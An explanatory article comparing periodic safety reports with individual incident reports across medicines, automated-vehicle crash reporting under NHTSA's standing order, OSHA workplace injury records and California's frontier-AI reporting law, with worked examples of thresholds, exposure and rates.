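# Periodic Safety Reports Alongside Individual Incident Reports

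## What a periodic safety report is

A periodic safety report is a document that a company or other organisation produces on a fixed schedule to cover the safety of a product or activity over a stated period. Many safety laws require it alongside individual incident reports, each of which covers one event and is due within hours, days or weeks of its discovery. Drug makers file both kinds. Employers, medical-device manufacturers, banks, online platforms and, under a 2025 California law, the largest developers of AI models also file both in some form.

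When a patient dies after taking a medicine, the regulator needs to know quickly, even if the account is incomplete. But a single death, however well the doctor describes it, can't show whether the medicine is becoming more dangerous. To judge that, the regulator also needs the other cases, a rough idea of how many people took the medicine, and an assessment of all the evidence together.

### One product, two routes

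Suppose a company has begun selling a new migraine tablet in Europe. On 3 March a hospital doctor in Lisbon tells the company that a patient on the tablet has a serious liver injury. European rules allow 15 days for such a case, so the company must report it by 18 March. *International Reporting of Periodic Drug-Safety Update Summaries* (1992), written by regulators and manufacturers convened by the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), set the minimum contents of such a report as an identifiable source, a patient, a suspect drug and a suspect reaction. The company does not have to show that the tablet caused the injury.

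The Lisbon patient's case appears again that summer in the company's periodic report. Because the tablet is new, the company owes a report every six months, and the current half-year closes on 30 June. Its safety staff count twelve serious liver injuries since January, against six in the previous half-year. Cases doubled because use doubled, from about 200,000 patient-months (one patient taking the tablet for one month) to about 400,000, based on sales. The rate in both periods is 3 injuries per 100,000 patient-months.

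When the staff read the twelve cases together, however, they notice that nine of the patients were also taking the same antibiotic. None of the twelve doctors could have noticed this, since each saw only one patient. It isn't proof of anything yet, because nine in twelve is what one would expect if three-quarters of all the tablet's users take that antibiotic. Drug-safety staff would call it a signal, meaning information that suggests a new or changed link between a product and a harm and is strong enough to investigate.

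Most of the differences between the two reports follow from what triggers them. An individual report is written only after an event, whereas a periodic report is due on a set date, even after a quiet half-year. The current international standard for medicines comes from ICH, the body through which regulators and drug makers agree common rules. Published by the European Medicines Agency (EMA) as *ICH guideline E2C (R2) on periodic benefit-risk evaluation report (PBRER)* (2013), it tells companies to complete every section and to state where they have no information. This gives the regulator a statement that the company looked and found nothing, though it can look like form-filling. With incident reports alone, the regulator can't tell whether an absence of reports means that the product is safe or that the company has stopped looking.

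Periodic reporting is slow. The guideline allows 70 days to write a report on six or twelve months of data, which gives the tablet's maker until 8 September. A liver injury from the first days of January would take about eight months to reach the regulator by this route. CIOMS accordingly wrote that a safety update "by its nature is not an alert", and EMA goes further, saying that the periodic report should not be used to give first notice of significant new safety information or to detect new concerns. The guideline assumes that companies analyse their data continuously, so the tablet's maker should have found the antibiotic pattern as the cases came in. The company must then use the periodic report to set out the finding, weigh it and propose what to do.

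The two reports also have different readers. Whoever receives the Lisbon report has to decide whether it calls for action now, while the assessor of the September report has to decide whether the leaflet in the box, or the licence itself, should change.

### Threshold, lock point, exposure

A reporting threshold is the rule that determines whether an event must be reported, and by which route. In the scheme CIOMS described, the fast route was for reactions that were both serious (fatal, life-threatening, disabling, or requiring or prolonging a hospital stay) and "unlabeled", meaning absent from the manufacturer's own core list of the drug's known effects. The threshold changes when the list does. Once the company adds liver injury to the list, the next liver injury no longer qualifies for the fast route, though it may be just as bad for the patient. If such injuries then become more common,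 the increase should appear in the periodic report. The CIOMS group asked manufacturers to discuss any increased frequency of known harms, but did not resolve what standard they should use to judge an increase.

The reporting interval is the period that a periodic report covers, which for the tablet is January to June. The data lock point, here 30 June, is the date after which new data no longer enter that report. A liver injury reported to the company on 4 July belongs to the next interval, although the report format for medicines has a section for important late information. Without a lock point, the totals would keep changing while the report was being written. A shared lock point also lets regulators in different countries compare reports that cover the same period, so drug makers count their intervals from an "international birth date", the day on which any country first approved the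 medicine.

Exposure is the amount of use or activity in which incidents could have occurred, such as hours worked, miles driven or patients treated. It is the denominator of a rate, and often the least certain number in the report. CIOMS wanted counts of patients or prescriptions but acknowledged that up-to-date figures by country were not usually available, so its fallback was the tonnage of drug sold. Tonnage is only an indirect measure of patients treated, and CIOMS asked every manufacturer to explain how it made its estimate.

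Under-reporting is the share of reportable events that never reach the authority. Write it as *u*, and

observed rate = true rate × (1 − *u*).

If doctors report one liver injury in ten, *u* is 0.9, and the tablet's observed rate of 3 per 100,000 patient-months corresponds to a true rate of 30. Suppose a newspaper then runs a story and doctors begin to report two in ten. The observed rate doubles to 6, although the tablet harms as many people as before. More careful counting can't correct this, because the reports received don't show how many are missing. Rates from different intervals can be safely compared only if *u* has stayed roughly the same.

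### Four documents under one name

People use "periodic report" for at least four different things, and a reader who mistakes one for another will expect too much of it.

Some reports with a monthly deadline are still individual incident reports by the definition above. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires companies to report severe crashes involving automated driving within five days. Under its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), companies report certain lesser crashes on a form marked "Monthly", due by the fifteenth of the following month. Each monthly filing describes one crash, and a company with no such crash files nothing.

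Other periodic reports are statistical totals. An American employer's yearly injury summary gives the number of cases and the days of work lost, and an online platform's transparency report gives the number of posts it removed. These totals come without a narrative and usually without an argument, so the reader has to judge whether 40 injuries in a year is a good result.

The medicine report is an analytical review, called the periodic safety update report (PSUR) in Europe. EMA's *Periodic safety update reports (PSURs)* gives its purpose as a critical analysis of the balance between a medicine's risks and benefits. The report contains tables of totals, but the company must also reason from them to a conclusion. Ebbers, Mantel-Teeuwisse and colleagues (2012), in *The role of Periodic Safety Update Reports in the safety management*, examined 70 PSURs for biotechnology medicines, submitted between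 July 2008 and June 2010. The median report had 396 pages, or 69 without the appendices, and drew on 305 case reports, while the longest had 30,901 pages. CIOMS had recommended a narrative of about ten pages.

The newest kind of periodic safety report summarises assessments of future risk. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a "frontier developer" as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose AI model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and a "large" one as one that also has yearly revenue above $500 million. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of such models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they set. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or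 serious injuries or to over $1 billion in property damage. Because the summaries cover what might happen, a developer could file them for years without having had an incident.

### Where the two reports come from

An early large-scale model for periodic safety reports came from workplaces. The US Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 provided for employers to keep records of work-related deaths, injuries and illnesses, except minor injuries that needed only first aid, and to report on them periodically. In the resulting system, the employer enters each case as a line in a log and totals the columns once a year. Anyone with both the log and the summary can check one against the other, which few later regimes allow.

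In medicine, the single-case form came before the periodic summary. A CIOMS working group published its first report on a common form for individual suspected reactions in 1987 and its final version in 1990. Some countries lacked the capacity to analyse single cases from abroad, so a second group began work in late 1989 on a summary they could use instead.

Periodic reports existed before that group began its work. CIOMS surveyed the existing rules and found them inconsistent: Italy required an update every January and July, Germany after two years, after five, and every five years from then on, and the United States every quarter for three years and then yearly. A manufacturer selling in all three countries had to write different documents about the same drug, covering different periods. The group proposed a single format, with data locked every six months and the report ready 45 days later.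 Ten manufacturers tested it on their own products before the group settled the text in 1991. Ebbers and colleagues date the modern PSUR to the version published in 1992. ICH issued its own guideline in 1996, and the revision now in force adds a formal evaluation of benefit, on the reasoning that a risk means little unless it is weighed against the benefit to the patient.

The arrangement moved both work and judgement from the regulator to the company. An authority that receives single cases can decide for itself which ones belong together, but in a summary the manufacturer has already sorted the cases, estimated the exposure and drafted the conclusion. The manufacturer usually knows its product best, but it also has the most to lose from bad news about it.

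### The regimes side by side

The table sets out the main arrangements in seven fields. The entries are simplified, and most regimes have exceptions.

| Field | Fast report | Scheduled report | Frequency | Recipient of scheduled report | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated vehicles (US) | Severe crashes, 5 days | Lesser crashes, one filing each | Monthly, if a crash occurred | Road-safety regulator | Mostly |
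| Workplaces (US) | Deaths, 8 hours; hospital admissions, amputations and eye losses, 24 hours | Totals of injuries and illnesses | Yearly | Staff, by posted notice; for many workplaces also the safety regulator | Largely, where filed |
| Medicines (EU) | Serious suspected reactions, 15 days | Review of risks and benefits (PSUR) | Six-monthly, then yearly, then three-yearly, unless regulators set another cycle | Medicines regulators | Outcomes, not routinely the full report |
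| Medical devices (US) | Deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions, usually 30 days | Summaries of similar malfunctions, for eligible devices | Quarterly | Food and Drug Administration | Yes |
| Banks (US) | Serious computer incidents, 36 hours | Records of operational losses, from the largest banks | Quarterly | Federal Reserve | No |
| Online platforms (EU) | Reasons for each moderation decision, without undue delay | Totals of moderation decisions | Yearly; six-monthly for the largest | General public | Yes |
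| Frontier AI (California) | Critical safety incidents, 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Summaries of assessed catastrophic risk from internal use | Three-monthly, or another reasonable schedule | State Office of Emergency Services | No |

Individual and periodic reports do not always cover the same events. With medicines they overlap by design, so the Lisbon case is reported individually in March and counted in a table of totals in September. Under the NHTSA order, a crash reportable within five days never appears in a monthly filing. The American bank row pairs individual reports of computer failures with periodic reports of financial losses of every kind, so a fraud may appear only in the periodic reports. The comparison fits platforms least well, because a decision to remove a post is not in itself an accident.

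California keeps incident reporting and periodic reporting largely separate. It requires reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days and reports on risk assessments every three months. Critical safety incidents are a narrow class that includes loss of control of a model causing death or injury. Both kinds of filing are exempt from the state's public-records law, but the state must publish an anonymised summary of the incidents every year from January 2027.

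The central question, what a summary can show that its component cases cannot, applies differently to different reports. It fits medicines and workplaces, where the cases exist and somebody adds them up. For the monthly crash filings, it applies to the work of whoever later pools them, and for California's risk summaries, we first need to identify the components. Even where the question fits easily, a summary contains both patterns in the combined data and the company's account of those patterns. The steady injury rate and the shared antibiotic came from combining twelve records with a sales figure, and a regulator with the same data could have found both, but the report it reads in September gives the company's account.

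## Sorting crashes between urgent and monthly reports

A reporting threshold determines which events need a fast report, which can wait for a scheduled one, and which need no report at all. NHTSA's standing order on automated driving shows how much the choice of threshold matters. The agency first issued the order in 2021 and has changed the threshold twice since. It publishes most of what companies file, so outsiders can see which kinds of events get reported.

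The order covers automated driving systems and Level 2 driver assistance. An automated driving system, such as the one in Waymo's robotaxis, does all the driving, at least within set limits of place or conditions. Level 2 driver assistance steers and controls speed at the same time, but the human driver has to keep watching the road. A crash falls under the order only if it happened on a publicly accessible American road and the system was on at some point from 30 seconds before the crash to the end of the crash.

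### The rule since June 2025

Under the third amendment, which took effect on 16 June 2025, a company must report a crash to NHTSA within five calendar days if someone dies or goes to hospital for treatment, if a vehicle strikes a pedestrian, cyclist or other "vulnerable road user", or if an airbag deploys. For automated driving systems, but not for driver assistance, a crash also qualifies if any vehicle is towed away. The passenger who goes to hospital or the airbag that deploys can be in any vehicle involved in the crash.

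Monthly reports are required only for automated driving systems and are due on the fifteenth of the following month. They cover crashes in which the company expects property damage to exceed $1,000. They also cover crashes with less damage if the automated vehicle was the only vehicle involved, or if it struck another vehicle or an object. The crashes that require neither an urgent nor a monthly report are mainly those in which another car does minor damage to an automated one.

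Only companies that NHTSA has named and served with the order have to file. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) puts their number at 106, among them carmakers, suppliers and fleet operators. When two companies share responsibility for a vehicle, one report is enough unless the other company has materially different information. The reporting deadline runs from when a company has "notice" of a crash, which includes press stories, customer complaints and lawsuits that it hasn't verified. Late or untruthful reporting can bring a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

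### Three invented crashes

Suppose a robotaxi operator learns of three crashes on Tuesday 3 November 2026, each involving one of its driverless cars.

In the first, the car clips a bicycle while turning right. The bicycle's wheel bends, and the cyclist is unhurt. Because the car struck a vulnerable road user, the operator must report by Sunday 8 November, and the weekend does not extend the deadline.

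In the second, the car scrapes a concrete post while leaving a parking bay on a public street, doing $300 of damage to its own door. The damage is well below $1,000, but the car is the only vehicle involved, so the crash goes in a monthly report, due by 15 December.

In the third case, the car is waiting at a red light when another driver bumps it from behind at walking pace. The damage comes to $700, and a passenger complains of a sore neck but declines an ambulance. The operator reports nothing. The monthly route depends on property damage and the fast route on a trip to hospital, so a minor injury triggers neither. NHTSA's 2026 notice makes the rule seem broader, because it gives "an injury" as an example of what keeps such crashes reportable.

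If the bump in the third crash had knocked a sensor out of alignment, and company policy forbade driving on, a truck would have collected the car. The crash would then have required a five-day report instead of none, though the collision was no harder. This probably happens often. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, a preprint that analyses the published files up to August 2026, counted 791 crashes in which only the reporting company's vehicle was towed, against 159 in which only the other party's was. In most crashes the automated car is standing still when someone hits it, so damage alone should have produced the opposite imbalance. Jang attributes the higher count for company vehicles to the operators' recovery policies.

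### What each amendment took out of view

The original order had shorter deadlines and almost no minimum threshold for reporting. According to Inside Global Tech (2021), a law firm's blog, companies had one day to report a severe crash and ten days to update the report. They also had to file every month, even if only to confirm that they had nothing to report. NHTSA's *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) changed the filing portal but not the criteria. NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023) was the first to change the criteria, giving companies five days to report crashes that qualified only because an airbag deployed or a vehicle was towed.

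| Event | June 2021 | May 2023 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, or vulnerable road user | 1 day, with an update at 10 days | Same | 5 days |
| Airbag or tow-away only | 1 day, with an update at 10 days | 5 days | 5 days; tow-aways for automated driving only |
| Other crashes of automated driving systems | Monthly | Monthly | Monthly, if damage exceeds $1,000, or the vehicle was alone or struck something |
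| No crash that month | Monthly statement | Monthly statement | Nothing |
| Two companies, one crash | Both report | Both report | One reports, unless the other has different information |

The longer deadlines delay information but don't remove it. The order no longer requires a scheduled ten-day update, but a company must still file a follow-up report on a severe crash when it learns something materially new on any of nine listed points, such as the severity of an injury. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a law firm's briefing, incorrectly concludes from the loss of the ten-day update that severe crashes no longer need follow-up reports.

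Other changes ended the reporting requirement for some crashes altogether. Since June 2025, manufacturers no longer have to report a crash in which a driver-assistance car hits a wall and is towed away, if no airbag deploys and nobody goes to hospital. Low-speed rear-end collisions below the $1,000 threshold are also exempt, though they may matter more than their repair costs suggest. If a software update made a fleet brake more sharply, following drivers would hit the cars more often, mostly at low speed, and companies can now leave those crashes out of their reports.

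NHTSA accepts that automated technology can contribute to a crash even when the vehicle is stationary, but says that, after thousands of reports, it has found that minor "fender benders" seldom give it anything to act on. This seems right for reports read one at a time, but is less convincing for reports read together, because minor crashes are numerous enough to show a change in behaviour before the severe ones do.

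Another loss is the monthly "nothing to report" statement. Under the old rule, a company with nothing to report for a month had to say so and could be held to that statement, much as a drug maker must complete certain sections of its report even when it has no information. Now there is no record for such a month.

Changing a reporting threshold also makes it harder to compare crash counts from before and after the change. If monthly filings fall after June 2025, the cars may have improved, or companies may have stopped reporting minor crashes, such as those causing $700 in damage. To compare the two periods, an analyst would have to apply the new threshold to the old crashes, which requires a damage estimate for each one. In 2026, NHTSA declined to change the 30-second window partly because doing so could make trends hard to compare with those under earlier versions of the reporting requirements.

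### The burden argument and the 2026 renewal

Companies objected most to the one-day deadline. They told NHTSA that it forced them to keep staff available on weekends and holidays and encouraged inaccurate first reports. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) largely agrees, noting that the agency's own follow-up often did not begin for several days and that most companies contacted it directly after a particularly noteworthy crash anyway. The document defends the five-day deadline on the ground that evidence may disappear if the agency waits longer, and monthly rather than quarterly filing on the ground that companies can change the software of a whole fleet over the air.

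In late 2024, Engadget's *Trump’s team reportedly wants to end NHTSA reporting requirement for car crashes* relayed a Reuters report that Trump's transition team had recommended repealing the crash-reporting order, calling the data collection "excessive". The administration kept the order but loosened it.

The agency expects 9,574 filings a year, at about two hours each, for a total of 19,208 hours, compared with 31,319 under the previous version. For automated driving systems, it expects the sorting rule to divide reports almost evenly, into 2,810 five-day reports and 2,615 monthly ones. It estimates labour costs at about $2.4 million a year, or roughly $22,000 for each of the 110 companies it expects to be covered. Costs will differ greatly between a big carmaker and a start-up with a few test vehicles, but the average does not seem a heavy price for putting driverless cars on public roads.

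These estimates come from NHTSA's effort to renew its approval to collect this information. The Paperwork Reduction Act requires federal agencies to get approval from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, before collecting information of this kind. OMB last approved this collection on 6 March 2023, for three years. NHTSA announced on 4 March 2026 that it would seek an extension, but by late May it was asking for a "reinstatement" of a "previously approved" collection, which suggests that the approval had lapsed in between. A lapse could matter in a dispute, because the Act excuses people from answering a federal collection that lacks a valid control number.

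The renewal left the reporting criteria unchanged. NHTSA received fourteen comments and rejected requests both to loosen and to tighten the requirements. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' association, asked for five business days instead of five calendar days. One commenter wanted driver assistance removed from the order, but the agency replied that those reports had informed numerous investigations. Others proposed independent verification, which NHTSA rejected mainly because it would delay reports, or the reporting of near misses, which it rejected because that would add to the burden. The agency plans to write the order into permanent regulations. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) lists five parts in the package of automated-vehicle policies that the agency announced on 30 July, and crash reporting is not among them.

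### From filings to crashes

The published files list reports, so a reader who wants to identify individual crashes first has to group the reports that describe the same one. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the web page that carries the data, explains that a company's update keeps the original report number but appears as a new version, so one crash can fill several rows. Two companies may also report the same crash. The agency adds a field that links reports of the same incident, but warns that the link can fail where a vehicle's identification number is missing or wrong.

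In Jang's preprint, the files for automated driving systems held 3,773 filings. Jang removed 437 superseded versions and another 83 filings where it was not possible to verify that the automated system was engaged. Jang then set aside 222 crashes in parking lots and merged 363 further reports of incidents already in the file. That left 2,668 distinct crashes, so counting rows would have overstated the total by about 40 per cent. NHTSA's linking field was more reliable than the agency's warning suggests, since Jang found only five pairs that it had missed.

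Misclassification is harder to correct. NHTSA reports that under earlier versions of the order, companies sometimes labelled driver assistance as automated driving, and vice versa. The label determines which sorting rule applies, because driver-assistance crashes have no monthly reporting option. Mislabelling can therefore wrongly add minor crashes to the automated-driving file or wrongly exclude them. NHTSA is working with companies on corrections. Its charts now classify crashes by the system in use before the crash and omit reports that don't identify that system.

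Companies also fill in the same field differently. To mark a car with no human driver, Waymo enters "None" as the type of driver, while Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi business, entered a remote operator. Jang found that selecting only "None" for 2021 to 2024 returns 455 Waymo crashes and one crash from all other companies combined. Anyone who treated those crashes as a sample of driverless cars in general would in effect be studying Waymo.

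The company also supplies the description of each crash and may ask NHTSA to keep parts of it confidential. Jang used a language model to judge from the descriptions whether a reasonable person would have called the police. The model classified 20 of the 112 crashes with an airbag deployment recorded elsewhere on the form as not warranting a call, in each case because the description didn't mention the airbag.

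A company has to learn of a crash before it can sort or report it. Robotaxi fleets record and transmit a great deal of data, but makers of privately owned cars with driver assistance may hear of a crash only if the owner tells them. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* cites two federal investigations of fatal crashes involving Ford's driver assistance. Ford learned of one crash from a social media post two weeks later, and of the other when investigators contacted it after a month. As things stand, a company that collects less data will also report fewer crashes. Consumer Reports wants companies to be required to report any crash they have the technical means to know about.

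### Counts without miles

Tesla's crash totals are hard to compare with those of other companies. By the end of 2024, Tesla had reported more than 1,500 crashes and accounted for 40 of the 45 fatal ones in the files, according to Reuters figures cited by Engadget. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, pointed out that Tesla also had more cars with driver assistance on the road than its rivals and collected more crash data in real time. The order does not require companies to state how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel, so nobody can tell from the files how much of Tesla's total reflects danger.

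Several commenters raised the matter in 2026. NHTSA answered that the order is meant to find defects early, not to support "apples-to-apples" comparison, and that it can ask for mileage when it investigates a particular company. This is a reasonable position for an agency deciding which crash to look into, but it means that the only nationwide collection of such crashes lacks the mileage needed to calculate crash rates.

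The mix of crash types can be compared without mileage data, though this can't show whether driverless cars crash more or less often than people do. Jang compared driverless crashes with police-reported human crashes and found that the share involving turns across another vehicle's path was less than half as large for driverless cars. Single-vehicle crashes also made up a smaller share. The reporting threshold can still mislead. When Jang counted any tow-away as a sign of severity, reversing crashes seemed ten times as common among driverless cars as among human drivers, but none remained when only tows of the other party's vehicle counted.

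To calculate crash rates, researchers have had to get mileage from the companies, and Waymo is the main one that publishes it. Waymo's own researchers, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, were the first to combine the company's crash reports under the order with its mileage and compare the resulting rates with human benchmarks. Their work appeared in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. According to Jang's summary, their 2024 paper covered 7.1 million miles without a human driver and found that the rate of police-reported crashes was 55 per cent lower than for human drivers, and the rate of crashes with any reported injury was 80 per cent lower. Their 2025 paper extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash, and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. An outside check was worth having because Waymo supplied the crash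 reports and mileage and its staff did the analysis.

That check came in July 2026 from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the description in each crash report for 2021 to 2024 to decide whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. They needed this step because the figures for human drivers include only crashes that reached the police, whereas the order also covers scrapes. Carrier Management (2026) reports that they judged 22 per cent of 736 crashes on public roads to be probably reportable: 89 involving Waymo, 50 Cruise, 10 Zoox and 10 other companies.

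Of Waymo's 89 crashes, 64 happened with no human driver, over about 50 million miles, a rate of 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same places had 900,509 police-reported crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million. Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* also reports that Waymo's rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix, 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles, 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, and 4 per cent higher in Austin. The Austin figure means little because Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there, and at the overall human rate one would expect just two or three crashes over that distance.

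The result depends heavily on which crashes the filter keeps. Dividing all 455 of the driverless Waymo crashes in Jang's count by the same 50 million miles gives about 9 per million, more than double the human figure, though this comparison is unfair to Waymo because the minor crashes that human drivers don't report go uncounted. For the two rates to be equal, the IIHS researchers would have had to wrongly dismiss about 140 crashes, roughly a third of those they set aside. Errors on that scale seem unlikely, though crash descriptions that omit an airbag deployment would lead to some wrong dismissals. IIHS also estimates, as CBT News reports, that half of human crashes with only property damage and a third of those with injuries are never reported to the police. The human rate is therefore also too low, which makes Waymo's advantage look smaller than it is.

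The finding also applies only to limited areas of four cities, according to Collision Repair Mag. The researchers excluded motorways because Waymo did not use them without a driver during those years. For Cruise and Zoox, IIHS had crash data but no mileage, so it could not calculate a rate. CollisionWeek's *IIHS Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash 68% Less Often Than Human Drivers* (2026) reports that IIHS concluded the federal monitoring system is inadequate to track a large expansion of automated vehicles.

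## Turning injury counts into rates

American workplaces report their injury totals for the year to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), along with the hours their staff worked. Anyone who has the form can therefore calculate an injury rate, which the crash files alone don't allow. Employers must also report any death or severe injury to OSHA within hours, so OSHA can receive the same accident twice, first as an individual report and months later as part of an annual total.

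### The urgent report and the log

Employers must report a death within eight hours and an amputation, eye loss or hospital admission within 24 hours, according to *Reporting fatalities, hospitalizations, amputations, and losses of an eye* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. Both deadlines run from when the employer or its agent learns of the event. A phone call is enough, and the caller has to give little more than the place, the time, the names of the injured, a contact and a brief description.

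The definitions are exact and sometimes odd. A lost fingertip counts as an amputation even without bone loss, but a severed ear does not. A death counts only if it occurs within 30 days of the incident, and a hospital admission only if it occurs within 24 hours, so a back injury that leads to admission a week later doesn't count. Most crashes on public roads don't count either, unless they happen in a construction zone. Employers that keep injury records must still log all of these cases.

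*Workplace Safety and Health* (2021), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes the three forms that make up those records. Form 300 is the log, Form 301 gives a fuller account of each case on it, and Form 300A is the annual summary. An employer has seven days to enter any case that involves death, loss of consciousness, days off work, restricted duties, a transfer to another job, or medical treatment beyond first aid. Firms with ten or fewer employees and firms in certain industries don't have to keep the forms, but they must still file the urgent reports.

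Employers must complete the summary even after a year without injuries, whereas NHTSA no longer asks robotaxi companies for that kind of statement. They post it in the workplace from 1 February to 30 April. A company executive has to certify it, and Mondaq's *REMINDER* warns that firms often receive citations for letting any employee do so. Many workplaces must also submit their figures online by 2 March. A paper copy does not meet this requirement, according to a court ruling in Michigan reported in Occupational Health & Safety's *Court Ruling Shows a Hard Copy Form 300A Doesn't Replace Required Online* (2026). *Fast-Approaching Deadline* (2026), a note from the law firm Jackson Lewis, sets out who has to file what.

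| Workplace | What it submits online |
|---|---|
| 250 or more employees, unless the industry is exempt | Annual summary |
| 20 to 249 employees, in designated industries | Annual summary |
| 100 or more employees, in designated higher-hazard industries | Log and incident reports as well |

A 2016 rule required every record-keeping workplace with 250 or more employees to send OSHA its log, but by the early 2020s OSHA was collecting only the summary. OSHA's *Improve Tracking of Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* (2023) restored the requirement, this time for workplaces with 100 or more employees in designated industries.

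The log matters because the summary gives little detail. The summary sorts cases into six categories: injuries, skin disorders, respiratory conditions, poisonings, hearing loss and other illnesses. A strained back and a crushed hand both count as injuries. The logs and incident reports distinguish them, and OSHA publishes the submitted data. In December 2025, according to GAO, OSHA added standard codes to the 2023 cases for the type of injury, the part of the body and the contributing event. Researchers can now identify, for example, injuries from repetitive motion, but the codes were added nearly two years after the last of the 2023 injuries.

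Two decisions in 2026 narrowed the range of cases that employers have to record or report, which can lower the recorded figures without making any workplace safer. National Law Review's *Fifth Circuit Vacates OSHA Rule Requiring Employers to Record Work-Related Mental Illnesses* reports that on 21 July a federal appeals court struck down the rule on recording mental illness, holding that "illnesses" in the 1970 Act means physical ones. ExxonMobil had disputed a $691 penalty for not recording an employee's post-traumatic stress disorder after a refinery incident in 2021. The precedent binds only three states, but striking down the rule has practical effect nationwide. In March, according to J. J. Keller Compliance Network, OSHA had also said that until further notice it would not cite employers for failing to report deaths and hospital admissions from COVID-19.

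### From cases to a rate

OSHA's incidence rate is

rate = recorded cases × 200,000 ÷ hours worked.

The injury rate is the number of cases per 100 full-time workers in a year. The calculation uses 200,000 hours because that is how long 100 people work in total at 40 hours a week for 50 weeks. Suppose one factory records 6 cases in 400,000 hours. Its rate is 6 × 200,000 ÷ 400,000, or 3.0. A larger factory records 12 cases in 1,200,000 hours, which gives a rate of 2.0. The larger factory had twice as many injuries but is safer by this measure, though with so few cases the difference could easily be due to chance.

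Hours are a better measure of exposure than headcount, because 100 half-time workers have only half as much time to get hurt at work as 100 full-time workers. Employers already have this figure for hourly staff but have to estimate it for salaried staff. Overstating the hours lowers an employer's injury rate, just as leaving out injuries does.

The rate also depends on which cases are counted. For many purposes OSHA uses a narrower rate, called DART, which counts only cases that led to days away from work, restricted duties or a job transfer. Suppose that 3 of the smaller factory's 6 cases and 9 of the larger factory's 12 were of this kind. Both factories then have a DART rate of 1.5, so the larger one no longer has the lower rate. DART leaves out cuts and burns that needed treatment but no change of duties. It can also fall when an employer finds ways to keep injured people at their usual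 work.

American warehouses show how much the choice of denominator can matter. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *COVID-19* (2023) reports that recorded injuries and illnesses in warehouses rose from 42,500 in 2016 to 80,500 in 2021, while the number of warehouses grew by only 14 per cent. The office took the difference as a sign that workers' exposure to hazards had increased. But the number of warehouses is a poor denominator, because one warehouse may employ thirty people and another three thousand. The injury rate, which allows for hours worked, was 5.1 per 100 workers in 2017 and 5.5 in 2021. Most of the extra injuries must therefore have come from more people doing more warehouse work rather than from the work becoming more dangerous.

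However, the rate was high throughout. In 2021 it was about double the all-industry rate of 2.7, and the injuries were often serious. In 2020, 39 per cent of warehouse injuries kept the worker off work for 31 days or more, compared with 23 per cent across all industries.

### What each report leads to

An urgent report can bring an inspector to the site while the machine is still in place and witnesses remember what happened. Until 2015, employers had to report a hospital admission only if an incident put three or more workers in hospital. When OSHA investigated a death, it often found that the same workplace had a history of serious injuries, according to the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *OSHA Needs to Improve the Guidance for Its Fatality and Severe Injury* (2018). After OSHA lowered the threshold, employers reported 4,185 deaths and 23,282 severe injuries between January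 2015 and April 2017, which led to 10,475 inspections. In another 14,834 cases, the employer investigated and was supposed to send OSHA its findings, with evidence that it had fixed the hazard.

That second route takes few resources, but the auditors had little confidence in it. They estimated from a sample that in 87 per cent of employer investigations, OSHA either had not justified leaving the matter to the employer or had closed the case without enough evidence that the hazard had been fixed. A fast report gets attention, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone outside the company will inspect the machine.

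The annual summary comes too late for any of this, but it shows injuries that never trigger an urgent report. If a warehouse had forty strained backs in a year and no hospital admissions, OSHA would receive no calls about them. The warehouse's summary would still show forty cases and a rate to compare with other warehouses.

The yearly records can also show that an urgent report is missing. Suppose a food plant's log for 2026 lists a fingertip that a slicer cut off on 10 April, but OSHA received no call that week. One of the two sources is probably wrong. The yearly summary would not reveal this, because it counts the fingertip with all other injuries. It totals deaths separately, so an unreported death should be visible there. Even so, the plant may not have missed a required report, since a driver's death on the motorway belongs in the log but does not need an urgent report.

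OSHA officials told the auditors that reviewing logs was one way they found unreported injuries. But a log may arrive too late for OSHA to issue a citation. The food plant's log is due on 2 March 2027, almost eleven months after the accident. In a 2012 case involving the company Volks, a federal court held in effect that OSHA has six months from a record-keeping violation to issue a citation. If the same six months run from the day the call was due, then by October OSHA could no longer penalize an employer that hid an amputation in April. It could still use the log to decide where to send an inspector.

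### How much goes missing

Neither stream is close to complete. The best-documented gap in the urgent reports is for amputations in Massachusetts, described in a 2018 audit by the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General. The state's health department looked for amputations in workers' compensation claims and checked whether employers had reported them to OSHA. Employers had reported 38 of the 120 most serious cases, which puts under-reporting, *u*, at about 0.68. For every amputation of this kind reported to OSHA, about two more went unreported.

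The audit's headline claim, that employers fail to report half or more of severe injuries, has weaker support. It comes from a 2016 evaluation by David Michaels, then head of OSHA, who wrote "perhaps 50 percent or more", based partly on comparisons with compensation claims. The auditors also asked the 26 states and territories with their own safety programmes. Nine replied, but only two gave an estimate of the unreported share, one below a quarter and the other about half. It seems safe to say that a large share of severe injuries goes unreported and that the share varies from place to place.

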